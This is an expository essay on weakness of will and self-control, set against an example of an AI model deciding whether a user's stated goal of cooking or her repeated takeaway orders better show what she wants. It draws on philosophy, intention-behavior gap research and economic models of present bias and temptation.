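# Weakness of will as a reason to favor stated goals over observed behavior

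## What is weakness of will, and what does it have to do with stated goals?

Weakness of will is the failure to act on a goal one holds because one lacks self-control. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, at first over whether it can happen. It also bears on the practical problem of how to tell what someone wants when she says one thing and does another. Economists have tended to go by what people do, and so have engineers who build systems that learn from their users. Weakness of will is a reason to go by what people say, at least some of the time.

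Suppose a woman tells the AI assistant on her phone one morning that she wants to stop ordering takeaway and cook. That evening she has food in the fridge, but she orders noodles from a delivery app. Her stated goal is the one she told the assistant. Her endorsed goal is the one she stands by on reflection, whether or not she acts on it. The assistant has a record of the statement and the order, and must infer her endorsed goal from both.

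### What the order shows

Revealed preference is the assumption that what a person chooses shows what she prefers. On this view, she preferred noodles that evening because she ordered them knowing she could have cooked. If she orders them on twenty of the next thirty evenings, the conclusion gets firmer. This reasoning makes some sense, since people like to describe themselves flatteringly, even to a phone, and ordering noodles costs money while stating a goal doesn't.

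The word "prefers" is ambiguous here. If it means only what she picks when both options are open, the inference is safe but doesn't show which goal she endorses. If it means what she would stand by on reflection, the inference holds only if nothing, such as a lapse of self-control, keeps her from acting on what she endorses.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that a person who judges that she ought to do something will do it unless she is unable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to cook" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer is a command to oneself, "Let me cook." Sincerely assenting to that command means carrying it out, if one can and if now is the time. So a woman who is able to cook and doesn't never really judged that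 she ought to. On Hare's view, if she orders noodles instead, it follows logically that she judged noodles best, which is a much stronger claim than that her behavior is good evidence of her judgment.

He had two ways to explain away what she said in the morning. She may have been unable to cook because desire overpowered her, as he thought passion overpowered Medea. Or she may have used "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to report what respectable people think about takeaway without agreeing with them.

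Both cases occur, but they aren't the only possibilities. Anyone who takes stated goals at face value risks the inverted-commas case, because people say things like "I should cook more" when they feel it is expected. J. L. Austin described a different case, in which he took two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when only one was his, and did so calmly, without losing control. The woman who compares delivery times and looks for a discount code is in Austin's position rather than Medea's, and she may have meant what she said about cooking.

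### Akrasia

Socrates takes a similar view to Hare's in Plato's *Protagoras*. He denies that anyone who knows or believes that a better course is available will continue with a worse one. He acknowledges that most people say they knew better but pleasure overcame them. He replies that they measured the pleasures badly, because pleasures close at hand look larger than distant ones, as nearby objects do. On this account, the woman believes at half past seven that noodles are the better course, and her failing is ignorance.

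Aristotle thought this plainly contradicted how people behave, and he devoted much of Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to the problem. He distinguished the weak person, who deliberates but does not act on the conclusion, from the impetuous person, who acts on a feeling without deliberating. His word for the condition, akrasia, is Greek for lack of self-control. Philosophers now use it to mean intentionally acting against what one judges at the time to be the better course.

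The modern debate about weakness of will starts with Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. A person acts incontinently (his term) in doing *b* if and only if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a*. The first condition excludes accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* give the example of a parent who has decided not to turn on the light over a sleeping baby, but sneezes violently and hits the switch. Pressing a reorder button because your thumb slipped is not weakness of will either.

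Davidson's puzzle comes from two principles that both look true:

- P1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do *a* intentionally if she does either intentionally.
- P2. If a person judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together they seem to imply that nobody ever does, intentionally and freely, what she judges to be worse. Davidson was certain that people do, so he separated two judgments that sound alike. "All things considered, cooking is better" means that the woman's reasons, taken together, favor cooking, while "Cooking is better", with no qualification, is a verdict. A detective can likewise grant that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. The akratic woman grants that her reasons favor cooking but doesn't conclude that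 cooking is better. As Tenenbaum explains, Davidson has her reach the opposite verdict, that ordering is better. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that a person should do what all her available relevant reasons show to be best.

Many philosophers think this leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. Sam says without qualification that it would be best to abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. If Sam is possible, as he certainly seems to be, people can act against their verdicts about what is best as well as against the balance of their reasons.

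This dispute has only limited bearing on how to infer the woman's goal. Davidson and his critics agree that when she orders, she thinks the reasons favor cooking. They disagree about whether the order also expresses a verdict of hers, but even if it does, in her own view she has insufficient reason for that verdict.

### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily, and that philosophers had been analyzing the wrong thing by defining it in terms of the agent's judgment about what is best. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and succumbed each time, we would call him weak-willed. If he instead admits the inconsistency without embarrassment and says he has never intended to stop, he is still akratic,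 and there is something wrong with him, but it isn't what we ordinarily mean by a weak will.

A resolution, in this sense, is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary desires she expects to have. Holton's example is close to the takeaway case. He judges that it will be better to work this evening, and right now that is also what he most wants to do. He knows that by evening he will want something else more, so he decides now, intending the decision to hold later.

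Holton defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in the face of the very desires it was supposed to defeat. Some revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, is sensible to drink after one day and would merely be stubborn to carry on. It is also reasonable to drop a resolution after learning that it rested on a false premise, unless the "learning" is a rationalization set off by the temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no purely descriptive test will do on this account, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect weakness of will from data. Even a complete log of the woman's evening, thoughts included, would not settle whether she ought to have held firm.

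Holton also claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will," but he later retracted this. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, review surveys by Alfred Mele, who told students about Joe, a smoker of forty years. Joe judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit that night, but never decides to. He breaks no resolution, yet 80% of the students agreed that he "displays some weakness of will." But when Mele put the claim in the negative, that Joe does not display any weakness of will, only 58% disagreed. May and Holton also point out that a reader could take Joe to have resolved to make the decision, in which case he does break a resolution. They ran their own experiments, which varied the two factors separately, and concluded that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster. Acting against one's judgment and breaking a resolution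 both incline people to use the phrase, but neither is enough by itself, and the moral character of the act also plays a part. "Weakness of will" is therefore best kept as the umbrella term covering both "akrasia" and "broken resolution."

### One without the other

"I want to stop ordering takeaway and cook" could report a judgment or announce a resolution. The sentence alone does not settle which.

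Suppose the woman's stated goal expresses only a judgment. She thinks cooking would be better but has made no plan to cook tonight. At half past seven she still thinks so, but she orders food instead. This is akrasia, though she has not broken a resolution. If the assistant asked her then what would be better, she would say she ought to cook.

Now suppose she did resolve that morning to cook dinner, because she knew she would be tired. By evening she has told herself that the day was unusually long and that noodles are the reasonable choice tonight. She orders them and would defend the order if asked at that moment. She is acting on her present judgment, so there is no akrasia. But she has given up her resolution under the very pressure it was meant to withstand, and if she was unreasonable to do so, it is a broken resolution.

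The two can also occur together, when she has resolved to cook, still thinks cooking is better, and orders food anyway. The philosopher Alison McIntyre thinks this combination is typically more rational than the second case, because the woman has at least not talked herself into a false view of her reasons. She is also easier to interpret. A person can also be akratic with a strong will, a possibility Yao explores in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. If the woman comes home with a fever, judges that she should just order something tonight, and cooks because she said she would, her act matches her stated goal but goes against her present judgment, so a match between statement and act doesn't prove that nothing has gone wrong.

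In akrasia, a person acts against what she judges best at the time. The woman orders noodles while still saying, as she did that morning, that cooking would be better, so a listener can rule out that she has changed her mind about what is best. A broken resolution goes against an earlier judgment. In that case, she says in the evening that ordering noodles is better, and an observer needs a reason to prefer the judgment she made some ten hours earlier. An assistant that checked the morning's goal only by asking her at half past seven whether she still thought cooking was better would recognize the akrasia but miss the broken resolution.

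Holton does offer a reason, which is that temptation often shifts judgment in inappropriate ways. According to the abstract of *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), he holds that a resolution therefore includes a second intention, meant to block the shift. The paper's objection is that temptation can affect the second intention just as easily as the first. If the woman's new opinion of noodles came from her appetite for them, it deserves less trust than the opinion she formed in the morning. But this has to be true of her on that evening, and she may instead have changed her mind because her day was unusually long.

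### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for favoring what she said over what she did runs as follows:

1. The woman sincerely stated that her goal is to stop ordering takeaway and cook.
2. Her order that evening came from a failure of self-control.
3. An act that comes from a failure of self-control is poor evidence of the goal a person endorses.
4. So, in working out which goal she endorses, her statement should weigh more than her order.

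In the third premise, "poor evidence" does not mean "no evidence". The order still shows that she likes noodles and finds evenings hard, and both facts would be useful to an assistant that wanted to help her cook. The premise also depends on the assumption that a person's judgment about what is best is a better guide to her endorsed goal than what she does against that judgment. Philosophers dispute this assumption, both in theories of what makes a goal a person's own and in discussions of inverse akrasia, in which acting against one's judgment better expresses what one cares about.

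The conclusion is about what the evidence shows her goal to be, and it leaves open whether the assistant should order the noodles when she asks. Someone can be quite sure that a friend wants to quit smoking and still pass her the lighter because the decision is hers. In the same way, an assistant might conclude that the woman's endorsed goal is to cook and still place the order, because it is her money and her dinner, and because telling an assistant about a goal is not the same as asking it to enforce one. Deciding what the assistant should do requires further premises about her authority over her own evening and about what she has asked the assistant to do.

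The statement and the order would also conflict if the person had been insincere in the morning, had a mistaken belief in the evening (for example, that the vegetables had gone off), or had honestly changed their mind in between. So the second premise needs evidence of failed self-control beyond the conflict itself.

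## How often do people fail to do what they intend, and why?

Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention–behavior gap. In a typical study, researchers ask people how much they intend to exercise, and later ask how much they did. Many did less than they intended. If people often miss goals they sincerely hold, the woman's noodle order is weak evidence that she was insincere about cooking. Whether it is evidence of weakness of will depends on why people miss their goals.

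### How large the gap is

People with stronger intentions are more likely to act on them. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines six meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behavior across 465 studies. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behavior that goes along with variation in intention, which is less than a fifth.

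Even that overstates the effect of intentions, since some people intend to keep doing what they already do. A regular runner intends to run, and runs, but would probably have run anyway. When researchers control for past behavior, the correlation between intention and behavior drops to 0.22.

Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning people either to a treatment that strengthens an intention or to a control group, then comparing what the two groups do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 such experiments. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the control groups and changed behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much.

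Conner and Norman still call Webb and Sheeran's review the most comprehensive of its kind, and the later reviews they describe also found smaller effects on behavior than on intentions. Rhodes and Dickau's 2012 review of 11 exercise experiments found an effect of 0.45 on intentions and only 0.15 on behavior. McDermott and colleagues' 2016 review of 25 experiments on exercise and diet found effects of 0.64 and 0.41. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07), and behavior still changed by 0.20. So some of the 0.36 change in behavior probably didn't come from intentions.

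These averages do not show how many people fail. An effect of 0.36 could come from everyone acting on part of a new intention or from a few people acting on all of it. To count people, the psychologists Orbell and Sheeran sorted them in 1998 by whether they intended to act and whether they did. The most recent pooled figures of this kind cover 25 samples and 29,600 people, and concern physical activity:

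| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to | 4.2% | 26.0% |

(The cells add up to slightly more than 100% because each is a separate estimate.)

Most of the mismatch between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and don't, whom researchers call "inclined abstainers." For every person who exercised without meaning to, about eight meant to and didn't. Researchers often report the gap as the percentage of people with an intention to act who didn't follow through. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rhodes and de Bruijn got 46% for physical activity by this method, and the newer samples give 47.6%.

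Jekauc and colleagues argue that poor measurement makes intentions look less effective than they are. Researchers often ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then count the minutes they exercised last week, so someone who had flu last week counts as having failed to act on their intention. They would rather ask a person every day from Monday to Friday whether she intends to go to Friday's class, and then check whether she went.

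Exercise is also an imperfect guide to eating takeaway, because the woman wants to do less of one thing as well as more of another. Conner and Norman describe a meta-analysis of experiments that changed people's attitudes, in which the treatments had more effect when they aimed to increase a behavior than to reduce one. She may therefore be less likely to succeed than the runner.

### Causes other than temptation

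*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), published ten years after their meta-analysis, reviews why people don't act on their intentions. Several of the reasons involve no failure of self-control.

The simplest reason people fail to do what they intend is that they forget. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, 8% of the young, healthy participants forgot after a delay of only five seconds. When the participants had to divide their attention, 24% forgot. The woman stated her goal about ten hours before dinner, and if she doesn't think of it at half past seven, she is forgetting rather than giving in to temptation.

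People also miss their chance to act, especially when the chance is brief or when they have skipped a necessary earlier step. Someone may strongly intend to use a condom, for example, but not have one. The woman had food in the fridge that evening, but on another evening she might have meant to cook and not gone shopping. Money and time matter too. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behavior less well among people in deprived circumstances, and suggest that the same goal may be harder for them to reach.

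People also fail to act on their intentions because those intentions are vague. Someone who says "I want to cook" hasn't said what she will cook or when she will start. *From Intention to Enactment* describes a study of Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly. At follow-up, more than a third did not report doing so. Those who did had made more definite plans to exercise, had stronger exercise habits and had started with stronger intentions. Planning how to cope with obstacles made no separate difference once the researchers accounted for these factors.

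Habits can bypass intentions, because a familiar cue sets off the usual behavior before the person has thought about it. Sheeran and Webb report that experience with a behavior at first makes intentions steadier and so more predictive, but that once the behavior becomes automatic, intentions predict it less well. This weakens the inference from the woman's twenty orders in thirty evenings. By the twentieth, she may be opening the app because she has just taken her shoes off, and that order would then add very little to the evidence from the first ten.

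An intention can also change before it is time to act. Conner and Godin (2007), as summarized by Conner and Norman, found a correlation between intention and behavior of 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those with unstable ones. Instability seems to be common. In a daily study cited by Jekauc and colleagues, about half of the variation in intentions to exercise came from changes within individuals over time. So some inclined abstainers no longer intended to act when the time came. If they had also stopped thinking it best to act, they were not akratic, though some may have broken a resolution. Researchers can't distinguish a broken resolution from a sensible change of mind using only two questionnaires a month apart.

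Some intentions were probably never very firm. According to Sheeran and Webb, intentions based on a person's own view of the outcome predict behavior better than those based on social pressure. One would expect this if some people who announce an intention are using Hare's inverted-commas "ought."

### Temptation

Sheeran and Webb also count temptation and low willpower among the causes. People who do worse on laboratory tests of mental control are less successful at carrying out their intentions. People also talk themselves into exceptions, and may then undermine their intentions willingly.

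*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people give in to temptation in ordinary life. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg carried BlackBerrys that signaled them seven times a day at unpredictable moments. Each time, they reported whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the last half hour. If so, they reported how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it at least in part, and how much it conflicted with their goals. They answered 92% of the signals and reported 7,827 desires, most commonly to eat.

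Of these desires, 47% conflicted at least mildly with some goal, and participants tried to resist 42%. They acted on about 70% of the desires they did not try to resist and about 17% of those they did. Resistance therefore usually worked, although circumstances explain some of the inaction, since participants also did not act on 30% of the desires they did not try to resist. Resistance worked less well against strong desires, but participants still gave in to only about a quarter of the desires they rated "irresistible" and tried to resist. Trying to resist made little difference, however, for people who had drunk a lot.

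How often people failed also depended on the type of desire. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) reanalyzed the same reports in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* and found that people who tried to resist using media failed 42% of the time. People also found it hard to resist working, but were relatively good at resisting urges to spend money. They were less successful at resisting a desire the more often and the more recently they had already resisted something that day. This would fit the example of a woman who holds out until evening and then orders noodles, but the effect was small, and psychologists disagree about how large such effects are and what they mean.

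If people tried to resist 42% of their desires and gave in to 17% of those, they tried and failed to resist about 7% of all desires. These failures made up about 15% of the desires they acted on. Desires conflict with a goal much more often than people try and fail to resist them.

The 7% is not quite a rate of akrasia either. It leaves out people like Austin, who gave in without resisting, and includes people who resisted for a while and then reasonably concluded that they could have the cake. Acting on a desire that conflicts with a goal may also be the better choice, as when someone takes a nap instead of working on an essay. Nearly three-quarters of the people the researchers recruited were university students, whose days probably differ from those of a woman who comes home tired from work.

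The participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire had weaker desires, reported less conflict and tried to resist less. When they did try, they were no more likely than others to succeed. Hofmann and colleagues take this to mean that such people arrange their lives to meet fewer temptations. People who ask for limits on their own later choices have the same aim.

### If-then plans

If people often fall short because they forget or let the moment pass, a better plan should help them even if it does nothing for their willpower. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "If X happens, I will do Y." "I want to cook more" is a goal, whereas "If I have hung up my coat, I will put the rice on" is an implementation intention. The first half specifies when and where the person will act, and the second half specifies how (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011). This ties the action to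 a cue, so that after hanging up their coat, the person can start cooking without having to decide again.

The plans work fairly well. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, in which such plans helped people attain their goals, with an average effect size of 0.65. In a more recent collection of 642 tests, effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. They were larger when people put the plan in if-then form and rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison with the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran found for strengthening intentions, but many people who want a goal enough still seem to need help reaching it.

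The effect of a plan can help show whether a stated goal is real. A plan to put the rice on gives the woman no new reason to cook, so if she cooks more often once she has the plan, she very likely wanted to cook already. Someone who said "I should cook" only because it was expected of her would have little reason to follow the plan.

One could object that making a plan also makes people more committed, so that the plan creates the goal it appears to reveal. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. In the study, 543 people set personal goals with the help of chatbots. Chatbots that guided people step by step and commented on their answers helped them write better goals and better if-then plans, but did not make them more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on their plans. A plan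 can thus improve without the person wanting the goal more. The study doesn't rule out the objection, because the comparison group also set goals, and setting a goal at all might be what commits people.

A plan's success alone doesn't show why the person had been failing. Hanging up her coat may simply have reminded the woman to cook. But people also make plans to resist temptation, such as "If I open the delivery app, I will close it and take out the vegetables." If that plan works, the trouble may well have been weakness of will.

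Reminders can help separate the causes. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reminds people when they drift away from their work. Suppose the woman's assistant similarly mentions the vegetables at seven. If she then cooks, she had probably forgotten on the other evenings, although the reminder may also have shamed her into cooking. If she reads the reminder and orders noodles anyway, she didn't forget, and temptation or a change of mind becomes more likely.

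### What one lapse shows

The exercise figures give a rough estimate of how much one lapse should count. About 48% of people who intended to exercise didn't do it, compared with about 86% of people who had no such intention. A failure to act is about 1.8 times as likely from someone who lacks the intention. Suppose the assistant was 80% sure in the morning that the woman meant what she said. If the exercise figures applied to her, its confidence should fall to about 69% if she ate noodles that evening. If she cooked, it should rise to about 94%, because people who don't intend to do something effortful rarely do it.

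Twenty evenings of noodles are weaker evidence than twenty independent choices would be, because the same habit or the same late meeting could explain most of them. Still, an assistant that had watched her order noodles for a month should take seriously the possibility that she has given up on cooking.

But the 48% does not measure weakness of will, which depends on what people judged best when they acted. The surveys record only what people intended at the start and what they had done by the end. Sheeran and Webb list the causes of the gap but do not estimate how much of it each one explains, so there is no figure for weakness of will alone.

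## How can one person hold two conflicting preferences?

In the morning the woman would rather cook than order noodles, but at half past seven she would rather order. Standard economic theory gives a person one stable set of preferences, so an economist who follows it has to say that her tastes changed during the day. The theory also implies that she can't gain from having fewer options, since she can ignore the ones she doesn't want. Yet people do give up options, and some pay money to do so. Economists have built several models to explain why this could make sense. The models differ in which of the conflicting preferences they treat as the person's own, and anyone choosing between the woman's statement and her order has to decide which one is.

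### The planner and the doer

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) treats a person as if she were an organization with a conflict of interest between one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of her life. Each doer controls her consumption in one period and cares only about that consumption. If unconstrained, the first doer would borrow against all her future income and spend it at once. The planner cares about how well all the doers fare.

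The planner can control the doers in two ways. She can impose a rule that limits what a doer is able to do, such as a ban on borrowing. Or she can leave him free to choose and change what he enjoys, for instance by making him feel guilty. Even when guilt gets the woman to order less, it also makes her enjoy each order less. A rule avoids that loss of enjoyment but is less flexible. If she has locked herself out of the delivery app, she can't order even on the evening she comes home with a fever. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The officer judges borrowers as well as the owner does but doesn't keep the profits, so the owner may make him use a scoring formula even though interviews would be more accurate.

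This model treats the planner's preference as the person's own, and Shefrin and Thaler acknowledge the assumption this requires. They imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three in the afternoon, but prefers meat when dinner comes. Knowing he will change his mind doesn't settle what he should buy, because buying fish is rational only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. It makes sense for this second man to phone in his order at three, because he recognizes a systematic bias in himself. The woman resembles him if she says "I always do this" as she opens the app, but she is closer to the man with the fish if she simply wants different things at different hours.

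Shefrin and Thaler also borrow a distinction from the political scientist Donald McIntosh. A person's purposes are discontinuous if she wants different things at different times, and incoherent if she wants conflicting things at the same moment. Broken resolutions are roughly cases of discontinuity, and akrasia is roughly a case of incoherence. The planner and the doer can represent both, because the planner still wants her to cook while the doer is ordering.

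Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the model in a journal article, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) named the model among the contributions for which Thaler won that year's economics prize. Researchers have since used a similar pair of systems to model how people use media.

### Present bias

Other economists left out the planner and attributed the conflict to how people weigh the present against the future. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. If the factor is 0.9 a day, a reward in eleven days is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward in ten, and a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward today. Because the ratio never changes, a person who prefers the later and larger of two rewards will still prefer it when the earlier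 one is close.

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. Value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, so preferences can reverse as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 one period later, and the benefits are worth 30 one period after that. With *k* = 1, the weights on the three periods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so the person joins. Once he has joined, the cost of exercising is immediate and the benefits are one period away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he doesn't do it. Skalse and Abate note that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

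Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The present has a weight of 1, and later periods have weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, while β scales the weights of all later periods equally. Laibson set β to 0.6 when he drew the curve. A person with a β below 1 has a present bias.

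O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They say that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off when April 1 came. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe experimental evidence of such reversals from a 2007 study of very thirsty people by McClure and colleagues. When juice was available immediately, 60% took it rather than wait five minutes for twice as much. When the waits were 20 and 25 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. Present bias can explain this drop, but not why 30% still chose the smaller amount when both options required waiting.

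Suppose cooking costs the woman 6 in effort tonight and brings her 8 tomorrow, in money saved and in feeling better. Takeaway counts as 0, β is 0.6, and she does no other discounting. Cooking is then worth:

- in the morning, 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2
- in the evening, −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2

The effort and the benefit are the same size all day, and she has learned nothing new about either. In the morning both are in the future, so β shrinks both by the same proportion, and she prefers cooking at any positive β. In the evening β shrinks only the benefit, so she would cook if β were at least 0.75, because 0.75 × 8 = 6.

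Present bias doesn't affect which option a person prefers when all the drawbacks and benefits come later, so there is good reason to listen to the goals she states in advance. But if the assistant asked her at breakfast whether she wanted to chop the vegetables right then, her answer would be as biased as her evening order.

Plans tend to favor restraint, as one would expect if people are less biased when they plan than when they act. In *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, Laibson (2018) lists plans one seldom hears, such as watching more TV next year, eating more donuts or exercising less. He also asks whether self-reports are trustworthy. They may not be, since people might avoid announcing such plans because they sound bad. That would be another case of Hare's inverted-commas "ought".

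### Naive and sophisticated people

The woman's response to her present bias depends on whether she expects it. She is sophisticated if she knows how she will choose later, and naive if she believes that her later choices will match her current preferences.

In the morning, the woman values cooking at 1.2 and ordering noodles at 0. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will order noodles that evening, so she would give up as much as 1.2 that morning to bind herself to cook. If she is naive, she expects to cook anyway, so she would give up nothing to bind herself. Without a binding commitment, she orders noodles in the evening either way.

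People who don't bind themselves may therefore still be weak-willed. Suppose the assistant offers to block the delivery app for a small fee, and she declines. She may be naive about her weakness, she may have a β above 0.75 and be about to cook without help, or she may never have wanted to cook. If she then orders noodles, the assistant can rule out the second explanation, provided its figures for effort and benefit are right, but it still can't tell which of the other two is true.

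O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. In this example, a small change in what she believes her β to be greatly changes what she would pay to bind herself. If she believes it is 0.7, she predicts cooking will be worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 in the evening, and she would pay up to 1.2. If she believes it is 0.8, she predicts +0.4 and would pay nothing.

Self-knowledge can also make people behave worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order, and his β is 0.5, so he counts any future film at half its value. If he is naive, he plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday and takes the 8, because the 13 counts as only 6.5. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this. He knows that on the second Saturday he would take the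 5, because waiting would get him only the 8, which would count as 4. On the first Saturday that 5 counts as 2.5, so he takes the 3. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that he had no interest in the better films, when he would have liked to wait but didn't trust himself to do it.

Steady behavior does not prove strong self-control. In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) describe two naive runners with two weeks to train for a race. An easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week, while a hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race itself takes 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. Each runner multiplies future effort by a factor β, which is just below 0.5 for Alice and just above it for Bob. At the start, both routines seem to take about 8. Alice's slightly stronger bias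 leads her to choose the easy routine, and she keeps to it, for a true total of 15. Bob starts the hard routine, which would take only 13 if he finished it. In the second week, however, another hard workout seems to take about 9.5 in total and an easy one about 9, so he switches and ends up with 20. Bob abandons his plan even though he is less biased than Alice. Albers and Kraft add that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely between studies and between individuals, which makes it hard to know in advance whether someone is more like Alice or Bob.

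The basic present-bias model treats neither preference as the person's own. Laibson describes a consumer as a sequence of selves playing a game, each in control for one period and each with preferences about what the others do. The morning self wants the evening self to cook, the evening self wants noodles, and the game doesn't rank one preference above the other.

### One self who pays to resist

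Writing for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses the planner and the doer to explain why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) can explain this without dividing a person into selves. In its model, a person's preferences stay the same all day, but they include preferences about which options she will face. A tempting option can make her worse off even if she doesn't take it, because resisting it is unpleasant.

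They give each option two values. The first, *u*, is how much she values the option when nothing else is available, so that temptation plays no part. The second, *v*, is how tempting it is. The value of a menu, meaning the set of options she will face later, is:

max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

When the time comes, she picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The formula then subtracts the *v* of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she picked it. If she takes the most tempting option, its *v* cancels out, leaving its *u*. If she takes something else, she gets its *u* minus the difference in *v* between it and the most tempting option, which is the cost of self-control.

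Let cooking have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and let takeaway have *u* = 3 and *v* = 4. When both are available, takeaway scores 7 and cooking scores 5, so she orders. The menu is worth 7 − 4 = 3. A menu with cooking alone is worth 5. She therefore prefers to have fewer options, and would give up as much as 2 to be without the app. If takeaway were less tempting, with *v* = 1, she would cook, since takeaway would score only 4. Even then she would be better off without the app:

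| Menu | Takeaway very tempting (*v* = 4) | Takeaway mildly tempting (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 (she orders) | 4 (she cooks) |
| Takeaway only | 3 | 3 |

When takeaway is very tempting, ordering is the best she can do once the app is in front of her. If she cooked instead, she would get 5 for the meal and lose 4 to resisting temptation, which leaves 1. Gul and Pesendorfer would therefore not call the order a mistake. When takeaway is only mildly tempting, she cooks every night, and an assistant that looked only at her meals would miss the 1 she loses each evening by resisting.

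Her order alone also can't establish her goal, because it shows only that takeaway has the higher *u* + *v*, not how much of that total is temptation. A woman who thought takeaway was the better dinner, with a *u* of 7 and no temptation, would place the same order. But only the tempted woman would want the app gone in the morning.

This model treats her ranking of menus as her own preference, and that ranking reflects both what she thinks of the meals and how hard it is to resist temptation. She can't be naive in this model, because the ranking already reflects what she will do in the evening. If she doesn't mind having the app, the model implies that she isn't tempted by it, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin would allow that she might be tempted without knowing it. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that temptations don't add up. How hard it is to resist depends only on the most tempting dish, so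 if she cooks, resisting fifty restaurants is no harder than resisting the most tempting of them, which may not be true of delivery apps.

### Bargains between selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie also treats a person as a series of successive selves, and asks how they could cooperate. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he explains that a person sees each choice as a test case for her later choices. If she orders food tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will cook tomorrow. Her successive selves are therefore in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating once brings a gain but ruins later cooperation. On this view, willpower consists of what she stands to lose by giving herself reason to expect more lapses, and is not a separate faculty.

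The earlier example shows how this could work. Cooking tonight is worth −1.2 in the evening, and each later evening of cooking is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2. If she believes that ordering tonight means she will also order on the next two evenings, cooking tonight preserves the value of cooking on those evenings too. Her total is −1.2 + 2.4 = +1.2, so she cooks. Ainslie uses hyperbolic curves instead, which leave distant rewards with more value than the β version does. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) argues that people with such curves can resist a temptation while paying full attention to it.

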